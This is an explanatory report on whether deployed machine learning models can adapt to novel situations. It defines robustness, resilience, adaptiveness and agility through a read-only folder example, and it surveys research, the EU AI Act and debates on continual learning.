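# Can machine learning systems adapt to novel situations? Robustness, resilience and adaptiveness compared

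## How a deployed model can respond to a changed world

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step until the network responds usefully to its inputs. A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained this way on huge amounts of text.

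Most models' weights stay fixed during run time, the period after release in which people use the model. Telling a chatbot that it did well, for example, does not change its weights. To change them, the developer has to retrain the model in a separate process and release a new version. The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes how human experts collect data, design the training and rebuild a model that has failed in new conditions. The article reports on *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), which says that current AI still cannot learn as humans do.

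Fixed weights can leave a strong system unable to cope with something new. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) gives two examples from games. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had faced human players only a handful of times when one of them, MaNa, found a strategy it could not counter. Researchers also found a way to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in 14 games out of 15. Neither program learned a reply because neither could learn during use.

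Developers nevertheless have good reasons to leave the weights alone. One is catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads what it has learned across all its weights, so an update on new material can erase earlier skills. According to Transformer, researchers first saw this in toy models more than 35 years ago, and it still affects modern LLMs. *Memento-Skills* (2026) says that most deployed LLM agents are frozen because continual updates are costly and complex. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) adds that correcting even a single fact, such as who leads a country, risks side effects on the model's other abilities, and that one set of weights has to serve millions of users with different needs.

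Even if someone solved forgetting, a model that kept learning could come to behave differently for different users. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that "if it worked yesterday, it should work today," and he sees such differences as a problem for security and consistency.

Retraining is also a slow response to change. Balloch points out that it requires data from the changed environment, which some system has probably gathered while performing badly there. Somebody must also decide how large a drop in performance justifies the effort. Some systems, such as working robots, cannot always go offline for an update.

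### The read-only folder

Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that acts towards a goal, to count the error messages in a set of log files and save the counts. The agent works in a terminal, a text window where programmers type commands for a computer. It counts the messages correctly, then tries to write the results to a folder called /workspace. This would work on most machines, but here the save fails because somebody has made the folder read-only, which means programs can open the files in it but cannot add or alter any.

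The LLM produces only text, so it cannot act on the folder directly. The software around it, called the harness, interprets the model's requests, reads and writes files, runs programs and returns the results to the model for its next decision (*From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, 2026). According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a harness must have a loop in which the agent acts repeatedly, an interface to tools, control mechanisms and a way to manage the context. The context is everything the model can read while it produces its next output, including the user's request, images and the record of its past actions.

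The folder example comes from Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who use it in *When Successful Strategies Fail* to illustrate their definition of novelty. They describe a task as a triple (*I*, *E*, *G*), where *I* is the instruction, *E* is the environment in which the agent works, and *G* is the grader, a script that checks the outcome. A successful run in *E* may depend on an assumption that the instruction never mentions, here that /workspace accepts new files. A novelty replaces *E* with a changed environment *E′* in which the assumption is false. The instruction and the standard of success stay the same, and the agent gets no warning. In the pairs of tasks they build, the changed task must still have a solution.

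Distribution shift is an older and broader idea. It means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent's plan to fail. An LLM's training text almost certainly included many mentions of read-only folders, so the example may involve little distribution shift, yet the change defeats the agent's plan. Conversely, the log files could use a date format that appears nowhere in the training data, but this probably breaks nothing if the task is only to count errors.

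Whether the change to the folder is a novelty also depends on the agent's strategy and the task. Suppose a second agent has the same task, and the user has not said where the file should go. This agent reads the logs from /workspace and saves the counts in its own home folder. Reading still works, so the agent finishes without encountering the new restriction. If the user insists that the file must end up in /workspace, this strategy no longer satisfies the task, and any strategy that does will have to deal with the restriction somehow.

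The research programme SAIL-ON, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, also defines novelty relative to the agent. *NovPhy* (2023) reports its definition as a situation that violates an agent's implicit or explicit assumptions about the world. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) instead treats novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. It argues that under the first definition, two agents with different histories never face the "same" novelty, which makes them hard to compare. This is a real problem for test designers. Singh and colleagues address it by deriving their changes from one model's successful runs and then checking that other models encounter the same changes. The agent-relative definition still seems better for studying adaptation, because an agent doesn't need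 to respond to a change that breaks nothing.

### Where the response can sit

Zhou and colleagues describe how developers have moved the changeable part of a system outwards, from the weights to the context and then to the harness with its stored memory. There are therefore four possibilities for the agent and its folder: a change to the weights, the context or the harness, or no change because the existing behaviour already copes.

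| Where the response sits | With the read-only folder | How long it lasts | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The agent already saves its files somewhere else | Nothing has changed, so nothing can lapse | Developers, in advance |
| The context | The agent meets the error and picks another folder | Until the session ends or the text drops out of the context | The system, or a person who adds an instruction |
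| Notes or memory outside the model | The agent records the restriction in a file and loads it next time | Until someone edits or deletes the record | The system, its users or its developers |
| The weights | A new version checks that it can write before it saves | Until a later update overwrites it | Usually developers; in some research systems, the system itself |

A deployed model can sometimes cope with a changed world without changing at all. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using CartPole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent simulates the effect of each push and takes the better one. When the researchers changed gravity or the pole's length without updating the simulation, the agent's performance did not suffer, except at extremes where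 a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it threw the pole over at once. Presumably the agent only needs to know which push is better, and moderate errors in its physics seldom change the answer.

The researchers built this agent with fixed parameters, so it did not adapt to the new gravity, although its scores alone might suggest that it did. Developers can aim for the same result by training a model on many variations of its task. Balloch considers this attractive because it is simple, but he warns that in complex environments, covering enough variations may take more data, time and computing power than developers have.

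**The context.** When the first agent's save fails, the harness adds the error message, such as "permission denied", to the context, and the model computes its next output from the longer text. The output depends on the weights and the context, and only the context has changed. *Memento-Skills* makes the general point that if the parameters are fixed, all adaptation has to come from the input. The model may now produce a command to check the folder's permissions, and then one to restore write access, as Singh and colleagues suggest, or to save the file elsewhere if the task allows it. A change in behaviour that comes from the context, with the weights fixed, is called in-context adaptation.

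*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) calls adaptation through the context instant but says that the model never internalises the knowledge. A new session starts without the error message, so the agent may try /workspace again. Even within one session, the context has limited room, and Zhou and colleagues note that models tend to miss information in the middle of a long context.

A person can also make this change, for example by writing in the request that /workspace is read-only today. The agent may well succeed then, but it did not have to find out what was wrong. For this reason, Singh and colleagues count an agent's recovery as adaptation only if the agent discovers for itself what has changed in its environment.

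**Notes and memory outside the model.** The harness can save information for later sessions. In *Memento-Skills*, the agent keeps a library of reusable procedures, called skills. It retrieves a relevant skill for each task, carries it out with the frozen model, and uses the feedback to revise the library. The terminal agent could keep a much simpler record, such as a note that it can't create files in /workspace and should use the home folder. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that because such a record is ordinary text, people can inspect it, edit it and pass it to another agent.

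Agents write such things even when no particular rule of the task prompts them to. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports how often two recent models wrote and used tools and skills on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 small software tools per game and used them 132 times, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 20 and used them 197 times. Both models also wrote around four skills per game, but GPT-5.6 Terra read its skills back 12.6 times and Claude Opus 4.8 only twice, so some of Claude's skills must have gone unread. These counts do not establish that the tools or skills improved play, but they show that the system itself can make the change without a developer stepping in.

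A stored note affects the model only when the harness puts it back into the context, so notes have the limits of the context and some of their own. Zhou and colleagues observe that retrieving the wrong notes distracts the model, and if the harness misses the right note, the system behaves as though it had never stored it. *Decoupling Memory from Context* adds that many systems keep one growing file or an unsorted collection, which the model has to work through on every query. Notes can also become outdated. If an administrator makes /workspace writable again, the agent with the note will keep avoiding the directory until something prompts a correction.

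Developers can also write to this layer, or change the harness directly. For example, an engineer could redirect every save from /workspace to a folder that works, so the model would never encounter the problem.

**The weights.** A developer would not retrain a model because of one read-only folder, but could train it on many tasks in which some assumption fails, hoping it will learn a general habit of checking its environment or reading errors carefully. Every user of the next version then gets a model with that habit. The new model's weights are also fixed, so when it encounters a read-only folder, it either copes without any change or responds through its context. Retraining therefore improves the model's starting point for the first two kinds of response, but adjustments made during a task still don't change its weights.

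Some research systems do change weights at run time. Small automatic updates to a model's weights or internal statistics during use are called test-time adaptation. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) traces one version to early networks that stored recent information in "fast weights" and long-term knowledge in slow weights. Its modern example is Titans, which holds new information in dedicated memory parameters, apart from the base model's weights. A related approach attaches a small module, called an adapter, to a frozen model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can add, remove or replace such modules without disturbing what the base model has learned. The system in *Encode Once, Answer Many* generates an adapter from a document in a single pass, with no training run for that document.

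Open-world learning aims more ambitiously for a system that keeps adding to what it has learned. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps for an image classifier. The classifier must recognise when an object belongs to no known class, collect enough of these objects, group them into new classes and learn those classes without forgetting the old ones. Each cycle changes the system without a developer having to release a new version.

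The boundaries between the places where a response can occur are not perfectly sharp. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey that separates changes to an agent from changes to the tools and memory around it, acknowledges that adapters and modules like Titans blur this distinction. Usually, though, the places differ clearly in how long a response lasts and who is responsible for it, even though a user who finds the correct counts in the results file cannot tell from the file where the response occurred. Researchers who agree on all these mechanics still disagree about which responses count as adapting and which ones current systems manage.

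## What robustness, resilience, adaptiveness and agility mean

Some of that disagreement is about words. People who write about AI call a system that copes with change robust, resilient, adaptive or agile, often without explaining how these differ. This report uses each word in one sense. Robustness is maintaining performance under a disturbance without having to change. Resilience is regaining performance after a disturbance has lowered it, by whatever means. Adaptiveness, or adaptability, is changing one's own behaviour to suit new conditions and performing well in them. Agility is the speed of an effective response to a change.

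These meanings are fairly close to ordinary usage, but they aren't standard, and many published definitions divide the terms differently. A reader told that a new model is "resilient to environmental change" can't tell whether the change had no effect on it, whether it resumed working once the change had passed, or whether it switched to a new way of doing its task.

### Nine words and eleven experts

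The confusion isn't specific to AI. Galaitsi, Keisler and colleagues (2020), in *The Need to Reconcile Concepts that Characterize Systems Facing Threats*, tried to sort out nine words used for systems under threat, including these four. They interviewed eleven experts: nine academic journal editors (or their stand-ins) and two programme directors at the US National Science Foundation. For each word, the experts had to answer three either-or questions: whether it suggests ordinary, repeated threats or rare, extreme ones; whether the response deals with one type of threat or many; and whether the protection is part of the system, like an immune system, or separate from it, like a soldier's shield.

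Most of the experts took adaptability to mean a broad defence, and nearly all of them connected sustainability with ordinary, long-running threats, but they agreed on little else. Many thought the three distinctions were irrelevant, and some gave all nine words the same score on one of them. One expert suspected that he would answer differently if asked again. The sample was only eleven people, and other interviewees had suggested some of them. Still, most of them edit the journals in which researchers use these words, so there is little reason to expect more agreement among the researchers.

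Galaitsi and colleagues then used dictionaries, word origins and formulas from several sciences to propose a definition and a measure for each word. They proposed the following for robustness, resilience, adaptiveness and agility.

| Word | Most common answers in the interviews | Proposed definition | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare threats, focused response, separate protection | Withstanding disruptions without damage to function | The pressure at which the system fails |
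| Resilience | Rare threats, broad response, a tie on where the protection sits | Recovering critical functions and adapting after a disruption | Percentage of critical function recovered ÷ recovery time |
| Adaptability | Ordinary threats, broad response, built-in protection | Changing internally as needed after a disruption to become fit again | Population × probability of the individual change needed to survive |
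| Agility | Rare threats, focused response, built-in protection | Responding quickly to challenges and opportunities | Response time ÷ response time needed to avoid a penalty |

The measures have different origins. The measure of agility draws on sports science, where the word means changing the speed or direction of the whole body in response to a signal. A system that responds soon enough gets a value below 1, and a lower value means more agility. The measure of resilience is based on how rubber balls bounce. A perfectly resilient ball returns to the height it was dropped from. The measure of adaptability comes from population biology, where a species with little genetic variety is less likely to contain individuals that can survive a new threat. A single deployed model has no population to draw on, so for AI the useful part of this measure is the probability that the system makes the change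 it needs.

The "pressure" in robustness can be a physical load, and machine learning has a close equivalent. A network that sorts images into categories is locally robust if it gives the same label to any two inputs that differ by no more than some small distance, usually written δ. The largest δ for which this holds is a kind of breaking point. This measure works well for blurred or noisy images but less well for the read-only folder, which either accepts new files or doesn't, so there is no obvious scale on which to increase the pressure until the agent fails.

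Some of the proposals are also inconsistent. Galaitsi and colleagues include adapting in their definition of resilience, but their measure covers only how much function returns and how fast. Their experts most often thought of robustness as separate protection, but Galaitsi and colleagues call outside protection security and use robustness only for the critical function itself. That may be a sensible correction, but it means that even a careful attempt to reconcile the words had to reject how some people use them.

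Galaitsi and colleagues also claim that a fully robust system does not need resilience, agility or adaptability. This seems true by definition, because if no disturbance lowers a system's performance, the system has nothing to recover from and no reason to change. One older definition they cite describes robustness as resisting change without adapting the system's initial configuration.

The claim is much less useful as advice to designers, because they would have to know which disturbances to expect. Bennis (2025) makes this point about wireless networks in *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*. Engineers can build a network that survives the loss of a certain number of nodes, but it may fail if it loses more, and preparing for every possible failure soon becomes impractical. Developers who train a model on many variations of its task face the same problem. "Fully robust" only has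 a clear meaning relative to a list of disturbances, which won't include changes that nobody foresaw.

### How writing on AI uses the words

Resilience probably varies the most in meaning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) comes from the aviation, rail and car industries, where engineers must provide evidence that a system is safe before it enters service. It defines resilience narrowly, as a synonym for fault tolerance, which means that a system continues to operate after an error or fault.

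They picture this as a series of zones. In normal conditions, the machine learning component does its job. In a somewhat wider range of conditions, it still works because it is robust. Outside that range, the component fails, but other parts of the system prevent a general failure. They call this resilience. Further out, the whole system fails. The protective parts can be simple. A monitor may detect an error and switch control from a neural network to a more dependable controller that performs less well, or three components may vote so that two correct ones override a faulty one.

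None of this requires the model to learn anything, and Delseny and colleagues consider only models whose training ends before the system enters service. The choice of word depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the backup controller takes over quickly, the component has failed but the vehicle has lost hardly any performance. Delseny and colleagues acknowledge that their field usually defines resilience more specifically, as the persistence of trustworthy service despite changes, including those in the environment.

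*Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) defines resilience broadly, combining several definitions from a glossary kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this definition, resilience starts with risk management and contingency planning before anything goes wrong. It then covers withstanding and adapting to a disturbance while continuing to operate, perhaps in a degraded state, and ends with full recovery within a time that suits the mission. The definition therefore includes robustness and adaptiveness, as well as a good deal of planning by people.

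NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, is shorter but not much clearer. It takes its definitions from a 2022 technical specification by the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The framework defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. It considers a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep its functions and structure through change and degrade safely when necessary.

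Robustness and resilience are hard to tell apart, since a system that withstands an unexpected change has also maintained its performance in one more set of circumstances. When NIST contrasts resilience with security, it describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. By this description, a system that never falters has had no opportunity to show resilience, because it has never left normal function, although it is clearly resilient by the longer definition.

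Bennis complains that people often equate resilience with robustness. He separates three responses to a disturbance: resistance, in which a system keeps its state; elasticity, in which it returns to an earlier stable state; and plasticity, in which it changes its structure or its internal model of the world. These correspond closely to robustness, recovery without adapting, and adaptiveness, but he groups all three under resilience. He can do so because he defines robust designs as those that deal with uncertainties engineers know about in advance, and resilient designs as those that also deal with events nobody foresaw.

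The distinction between foreseen and unforeseen disturbances is hard to apply to a large language model, because nobody can say exactly which situations its training text has prepared it for. Two systems could also behave identically and still get different labels because their makers had expected different things. It is easier to check whether performance fell and whether the system changed.

Robustness, too, can have a broader meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a collection of definitions and tests for agents, define robustness as success under perturbations. Some of their examples fit the narrow meaning. For instance, an agent should give the same answer to three differently worded requests for tomorrow's schedule, which doesn't require a new approach to the task. But they also describe "fault robustness", or resilience to failures such as a temporarily unavailable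 service. They write that when an agent receives a 404 error because a server can't find a web page, a robust agent will refresh the page or check the address for a typing mistake instead of giving up.

This agent changed what it was doing because of what it found. In the same paper, Lassiter and Bent define adaptability as the ability to recognise that a first approach has failed and adjust the strategy in response to feedback, which describes the agent with the 404 error well. They also define resilience as withstanding, adapting to and recovering from disruptive events. An agent that reads "permission denied" and saves its file in another folder would therefore be robust, adaptable and resilient by that paper's definitions. Much of the overlap comes from the definitions they collect from other researchers. The overlap matters in practice because a score for success under faults can combine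 agents that never needed the missing page with agents that found a way around the problem.

In military writing, the meaning of "agility" has broadened. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) find that definitions of agility, adaptation, robustness and resilience overlap considerably in the literature on how commanders direct their forces. They see two basic ways to survive a shock behind these definitions, keeping one's form and changing it. David Alberts, whose work they build on, includes both in agility, which he defines as the ability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances. He divides agility into six parts: responsiveness, flexibility, adaptability, innovativeness, resilience, and versatility or robustness.

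On this account, robustness contributes to a military organisation's agility even when the organisation does not change. Speed, which most people associate with agility, is only one part of it, called responsiveness. Simpson and colleagues have a good reason for not wanting speed alone, since a fast response can easily make things worse. They think that armed forces are adopting AI mainly to make decisions faster, and they compare the danger to stock-market "flash crashes", in which automated trading programs acted too quickly for people to intervene. But it is enough to require that an agile response be effective, and robustness need not be part of agility for that.

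The table of definitions in Simpson and colleagues' paper also shows how hard it is to keep the six parts separate. It defines an adaptable system as one that changes itself to maintain a minimum level of performance after a shock and return to normal in an acceptable time. The entry for resilience describes the same result without the change. Yet Simpson and colleagues also define a resilient system as one that absorbs a shock and then reorganises itself, which is a form of change.

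Simpson and colleagues also want command systems to be antifragile, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that improve through stress. An antifragile system comes out of a shock better prepared for a harsher one, whereas a system that is merely robust or resilient gains little from it.

### Adaptiveness in European law

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, in the explanatory text at the start of the Act, describes adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that allow the system to change while in use.

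In its 2025 guidelines on this definition, the European Commission interprets adaptiveness as self-learning that allows a system's behaviour to change in use, so that the same inputs may produce different results. The Commission also stresses that the definition says a system "may" adapt, so a system doesn't have to be able to learn after deployment to count as AI. A model with fixed weights can therefore fall under the Act.

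It is less clear whether in-context adaptation fits this wording. The recital requires the system to change, while the Commission refers to the system's behaviour. The agent that sees "permission denied" and saves its file elsewhere clearly changes its behaviour while in use.

The comparison of results for the same inputs is harder to apply, because it depends on what counts as an input. If only the user's request counts, the agent may well respond differently to the same input after it has seen the error, which looks like adaptiveness. But if the input is everything in the context, it includes the error message, so the model has responded differently to a different input, as it would have done on the day of its release. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so different results for the same input don't by themselves prove that anything has changed.

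The case for calling a system adaptive is stronger when an agent stores a note about /workspace and loads it the next day. The Act defines AI *systems*, and a system can include the model, the harness and the stored notes. This system has changed through its own experience, and it now responds to a repeated request with a different action. The case is strongest for a system that updates its own weights during use, which is what people usually mean by self-learning. Recital 12 doesn't mention contexts or notes, so this ranking is an interpretation, and a regulator or court could disagree. The Act can cover a system that isn't adaptive, because adaptiveness is an optional part of the definition, but whether a system is adaptive could matter for the separate legal duties on systems that change after release.

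The legal meaning also differs from the everyday one in that the change doesn't have to be an improvement. A self-learning system that learns bad behaviour from its users would seem to show adaptiveness under the Act, even if it now performs worse.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sets a more demanding test. He calls a system adaptive to the extent that a substantial share of the decisions governing its behaviour meet three conditions:

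- The system makes the decision itself, based on the task and its context, and no human makes it from outside.
- The system can revise the decision when the task or context changes, without retraining, redeployment or a new specification from a human.
- Adapting to one task doesn't destroy the system's competence on tasks it has met before.

The last condition excludes some of the systems that fit the EU wording best. Kriuk argues that updating a model's parameters as new data arrives isn't enough to make it adaptive. The updates must also depend on the task, be reversible and preserve earlier skills, and he thinks many deployed systems of this type meet none of these requirements. A network that keeps learning but loses earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, is self-learning and changes its behaviour in use, but it isn't adaptive by Kriuk's definition.

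The agent in the folder example does rather well. It chooses the new folder without help, it can go back to /workspace when access returns, and it can't forget earlier skills through a weight update because its weights don't change. However, one good decision isn't a substantial share of all its decisions. Kriuk also doubts that large models adapt much on their own. People often adapt them by choosing a prompt, the settings for further training or the documents to retrieve, and in his view this moves the human work elsewhere without removing it. If a user writes in the request that /workspace is read-only, the agent doesn't meet the first condition, however well it then behaves.

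He also complains that a large language model keeps the same structure for every problem, even those that a much simpler type of model would suit better. Here he seems to be asking for more than his three conditions require, because a system can make its own decisions, revise them and keep its earlier skills while using the same network throughout.

### One change, three agents

An example with invented numbers shows how a system can have one of these properties without another. Three agents each succeed at 90% of their tasks, many of which involve saving files. At 9 a.m., an administrator makes /workspace read-only.

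- The steady agent falls to 88%. It already saves nearly all its files in its home folder, so it carries on as before.
- The waiting agent falls to 40% because it keeps trying to save in /workspace. It returns to 90% only when the administrator makes the folder writable again.
- The switching agent also falls to 40%, but after a number of failed tasks it writes itself a note to save elsewhere. By ten o'clock it reaches 85%, with /workspace still read-only.

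The steady agent shows robustness. Galaitsi and colleagues might call this resistance, their word for absorbing a disruption with minimal damage, since they reserve robustness for cases with no damage. That standard is too strict for a success rate, because in a test with 100 tasks, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how large a difference counts as a fall.

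The waiting agent shows resilience but not adaptiveness. The administrator did all the work, but Galaitsi and colleagues accept that resilience may come from perseverance as well as from change. They note that there is no common term for a system's ability to recover by perseverance alone. Such recovery is not guaranteed, since another agent might have damaged its own files while trying to get around the restriction.

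The switching agent shows adaptiveness. It also shows resilience, because it regained most of its performance and resilience doesn't depend on how it did so. Its agility is the one hour it took to respond. If its users needed their files by eleven o'clock, the agility measure that Galaitsi and colleagues propose is one hour divided by two hours, or 0.5, so the response came soon enough. The waiting agent has no agility figure because it never responded to the change.

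In this example, the proposed measure of resilience gives both agents their best scores when neither does anything about the problem. Suppose that "recovery" means the share of the lost performance that comes back. The switching agent regained 45 of the 50 points it lost, which is 90% in one hour. If the administrator restores access after ten hours, the waiting agent has regained 100% in ten hours, or 10% per hour, so the switching agent looks nine times as resilient. If the administrator instead restores access after half an hour, before the switching agent has written its note, both agents return immediately to 90% performance and score 200% per hour.

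A recovery score therefore needs to come with some information about how the recovery happened, mainly whether performance fell, whether the system itself changed, and whether the disturbance was still present when performance recovered.

| Did performance fall? | Did the system itself change? | Was the disturbance still present at recovery? | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No recovery needed | Robustness |
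| No | Yes | No recovery needed | Adaptiveness, if the change is what kept performance up |
| Yes | No | No | Resilience without adaptiveness |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Resilience through adaptiveness, if the change caused the recovery |
| Yes | No | Yes | Recovery with outside help |
| Yes | Yes | No | Resilience; whether the system adapted is unclear |

The CartPole agent belongs in the first row because it kept its pole balanced under altered gravity while its parameters stayed fixed. An agent that recovers because an engineer redirects its files, or because a user tells it about the restriction, belongs in the fifth. It hasn't adapted by itself, though the people and the software together may have. In the last row, the system did something different, but the disturbance had gone by the time performance returned, so the change may not have helped. Repeating the test with the disturbance left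 in place would show whether it did.

The answer to the second question depends on what counts as the system. When the switching agent writes its note, the system of model, harness and notes changes, but the model's weights do not. Two people can therefore watch the same recovery and disagree about whether the system adapted, if one means the weights and the other means the whole system. In the certified systems that Delseny and colleagues describe, a backup controller can replace a failing neural network. The network has not adapted, but the whole system has changed its behaviour to suit the conditions, in a way that engineers arranged beforehand. The three questions don't measure how inventive a response is.

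They also depend on how closely one looks at performance. The switching agent failed whole tasks before it changed its approach, so its success rate dropped. The agent in the original folder example runs into the error, picks another folder and finishes the same task successfully. A grader that checks only the final file records no drop in performance, and someone who sees only that result would reasonably call the agent robust. The log contains a failed save followed by a different command, which is evidence of adaptiveness. The same is true of the agent with the 404 error, which may explain why Lassiter and Bent could describe its troubleshooting as robustness.

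## The view that a model with fixed weights cannot adapt

An agent that can't write to a read-only folder and saves its file elsewhere has changed its behaviour without changing its weights. Some prominent AI researchers think this matters a great deal. They argue that a model with fixed weights finished learning before its release and afterwards only uses what it already knew, so people have to do the adapting if the world changes in a way that training didn't prepare it for. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means gaining new knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones.

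### Learning as a job for engineers

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially nothing". They contrast these models with a toddler who has a new toy. The toddler may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what the toy could do, and she switches between these ways of learning by herself.

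In AI, each way of learning has its own methods and data, and engineers decide the order in which they are used. An LLM first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text and then, in a separate phase, is trained on people's judgements of its answers. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik conclude that AI developers have outsourced learning to human experts, so the model has no way to learn from what happens to it.

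They think this explains some of the trouble AI systems have in real use, where they meet data unlike their training data. A larger training set can't solve the problem, because real life keeps changing and always produces more rare cases. Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer learning by trial and error in machines, makes a similar argument. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the two researchers consider the world far more complex than any agent, so the agent's approximate picture of it needs constant updating.

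These are good reasons to expect that a deployed model will keep meeting situations its makers did not foresee. They don't show that the model will fail in those situations, or that it can only update by changing its weights. For example, an agent that notes that /workspace is read-only has updated its picture of the world while its weights stayed fixed.

### A controller that decides how to learn

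Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a system with three parts. System A learns from observation. It turns raw data, such as video, into small prediction problems, for example by hiding the next frame. It then adjusts its parameters to minimise its average prediction error. Infants seem to learn in a comparable way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces.

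System B learns from action, as children do when they learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling. Its objective is to choose actions that maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Each system can make up for weaknesses in the other. System A learns only by observation, so it has trouble telling causes from coincidences, and it can't select the data it needs next. System B can discover solutions that nobody has shown it, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts. System B can use System A's predictions to test actions in simulation first, and it can treat large prediction errors as a reward for exploring. It can also look at or handle the things that System A predicts badly, which gives System A more useful data. Some game-playing programs already combine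 the two kinds of learning, but engineers set in advance how the two interact.

System M would take over that work from the engineers. It uses a few summary signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, to decide whether the systems that handle tasks such as processing images and controlling movements should learn or just operate, and whether their input should come from the senses or from memory. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik compare this to sleep, when the brain largely shuts out the senses and stops movement while it replays memories.

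In the folder example, the failed save might produce a large prediction error. System M would interrupt the task and have System B test which folders accept files. System M would pass the results to System A, which would update its model of the computer. System M would then resume the task. The next session would start with the updated model, so the agent wouldn't need a note.

System M would not learn during use. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik want to hardwire its rules for when to explore, plan and act, and to find those rules through simulated evolution. A set of numbers, φ, would serve as genes, specifying System M and the starting state of Systems A and B. Each agent would live a simulated life in which only A and B learn. A fitness score for the whole life would then guide changes to φ. People would design only the environments and the fitness score.

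This would take a great deal of computation, because a whole life yields only one data point for improving φ, and the process may need millions of lives. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik report no experiment with the full system and call it a tentative blueprint. They think fully autonomous learning across many areas is probably decades away. They also warn that a system with more freedom to explore is harder to keep aligned with its intended objectives. So the paper describes in detail what current models lack, but gives no evidence yet that this design would adapt better than a frozen model with a good set of notes.

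### Coaching an AI employee

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, made a similar complaint after trying to use LLMs at work. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. It bothered him more that he couldn't coach them. A human editor notices small things, thinks about what the audience likes and gets better over months, whereas with a model he could only keep rewriting the instructions.

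Patel compares this to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play without any practice. Patel says nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLMs, because playing an instrument depends on physical skills that are hard to put into words, whereas editing a transcript mostly takes skill with language. But Patel had trouble with written summaries even in programming. The coding agent Claude Code compresses long sessions into a summary, and he found that it would then often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

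In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he similarly takes the great effort AI companies put into examples and practice environments for particular skills as a sign that their models lack the core of learning. His example is robotics. People can learn to operate today's robots remotely with very little training, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet developers have to gather data in a thousand homes to teach the robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

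Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that the difference is one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that a model could do the same through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method of System B. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt expects that a fairly simple round of extra training would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just haven't made this easy for customers to do. If he is right, part of the problem Patel describes is that current products lack an easy way to do this training.

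Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called Patel's emphasis on continual learning "important and correct" in a November 2025 interview with him. Sutskever pointed out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning it when needed. He therefore imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student that doesn't know much yet and goes out to learn programming or medicine by trial and error. This is mainly an opinion about what companies should build, and is little evidence of how much current models learn during use.

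### Nothing learned, or nothing kept

People who hold this view often claim both that a deployed model learns nothing and that nothing it learns lasts. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a model must learn something before it can lose it.

Whether a model with fixed weights learns anything depends heavily on what "learning" means. Transformer describes learning as a model updating its weights. A frozen model doesn't learn by that definition, but we can't use the definition to predict what the model will do when it sees "permission denied". Dupoux, LeCun and Malik go further and say that a deployed model's mode of operation is fixed. That is a claim about behaviour, and an agent that reads an error message and tries something else is at least a partial counterexample.

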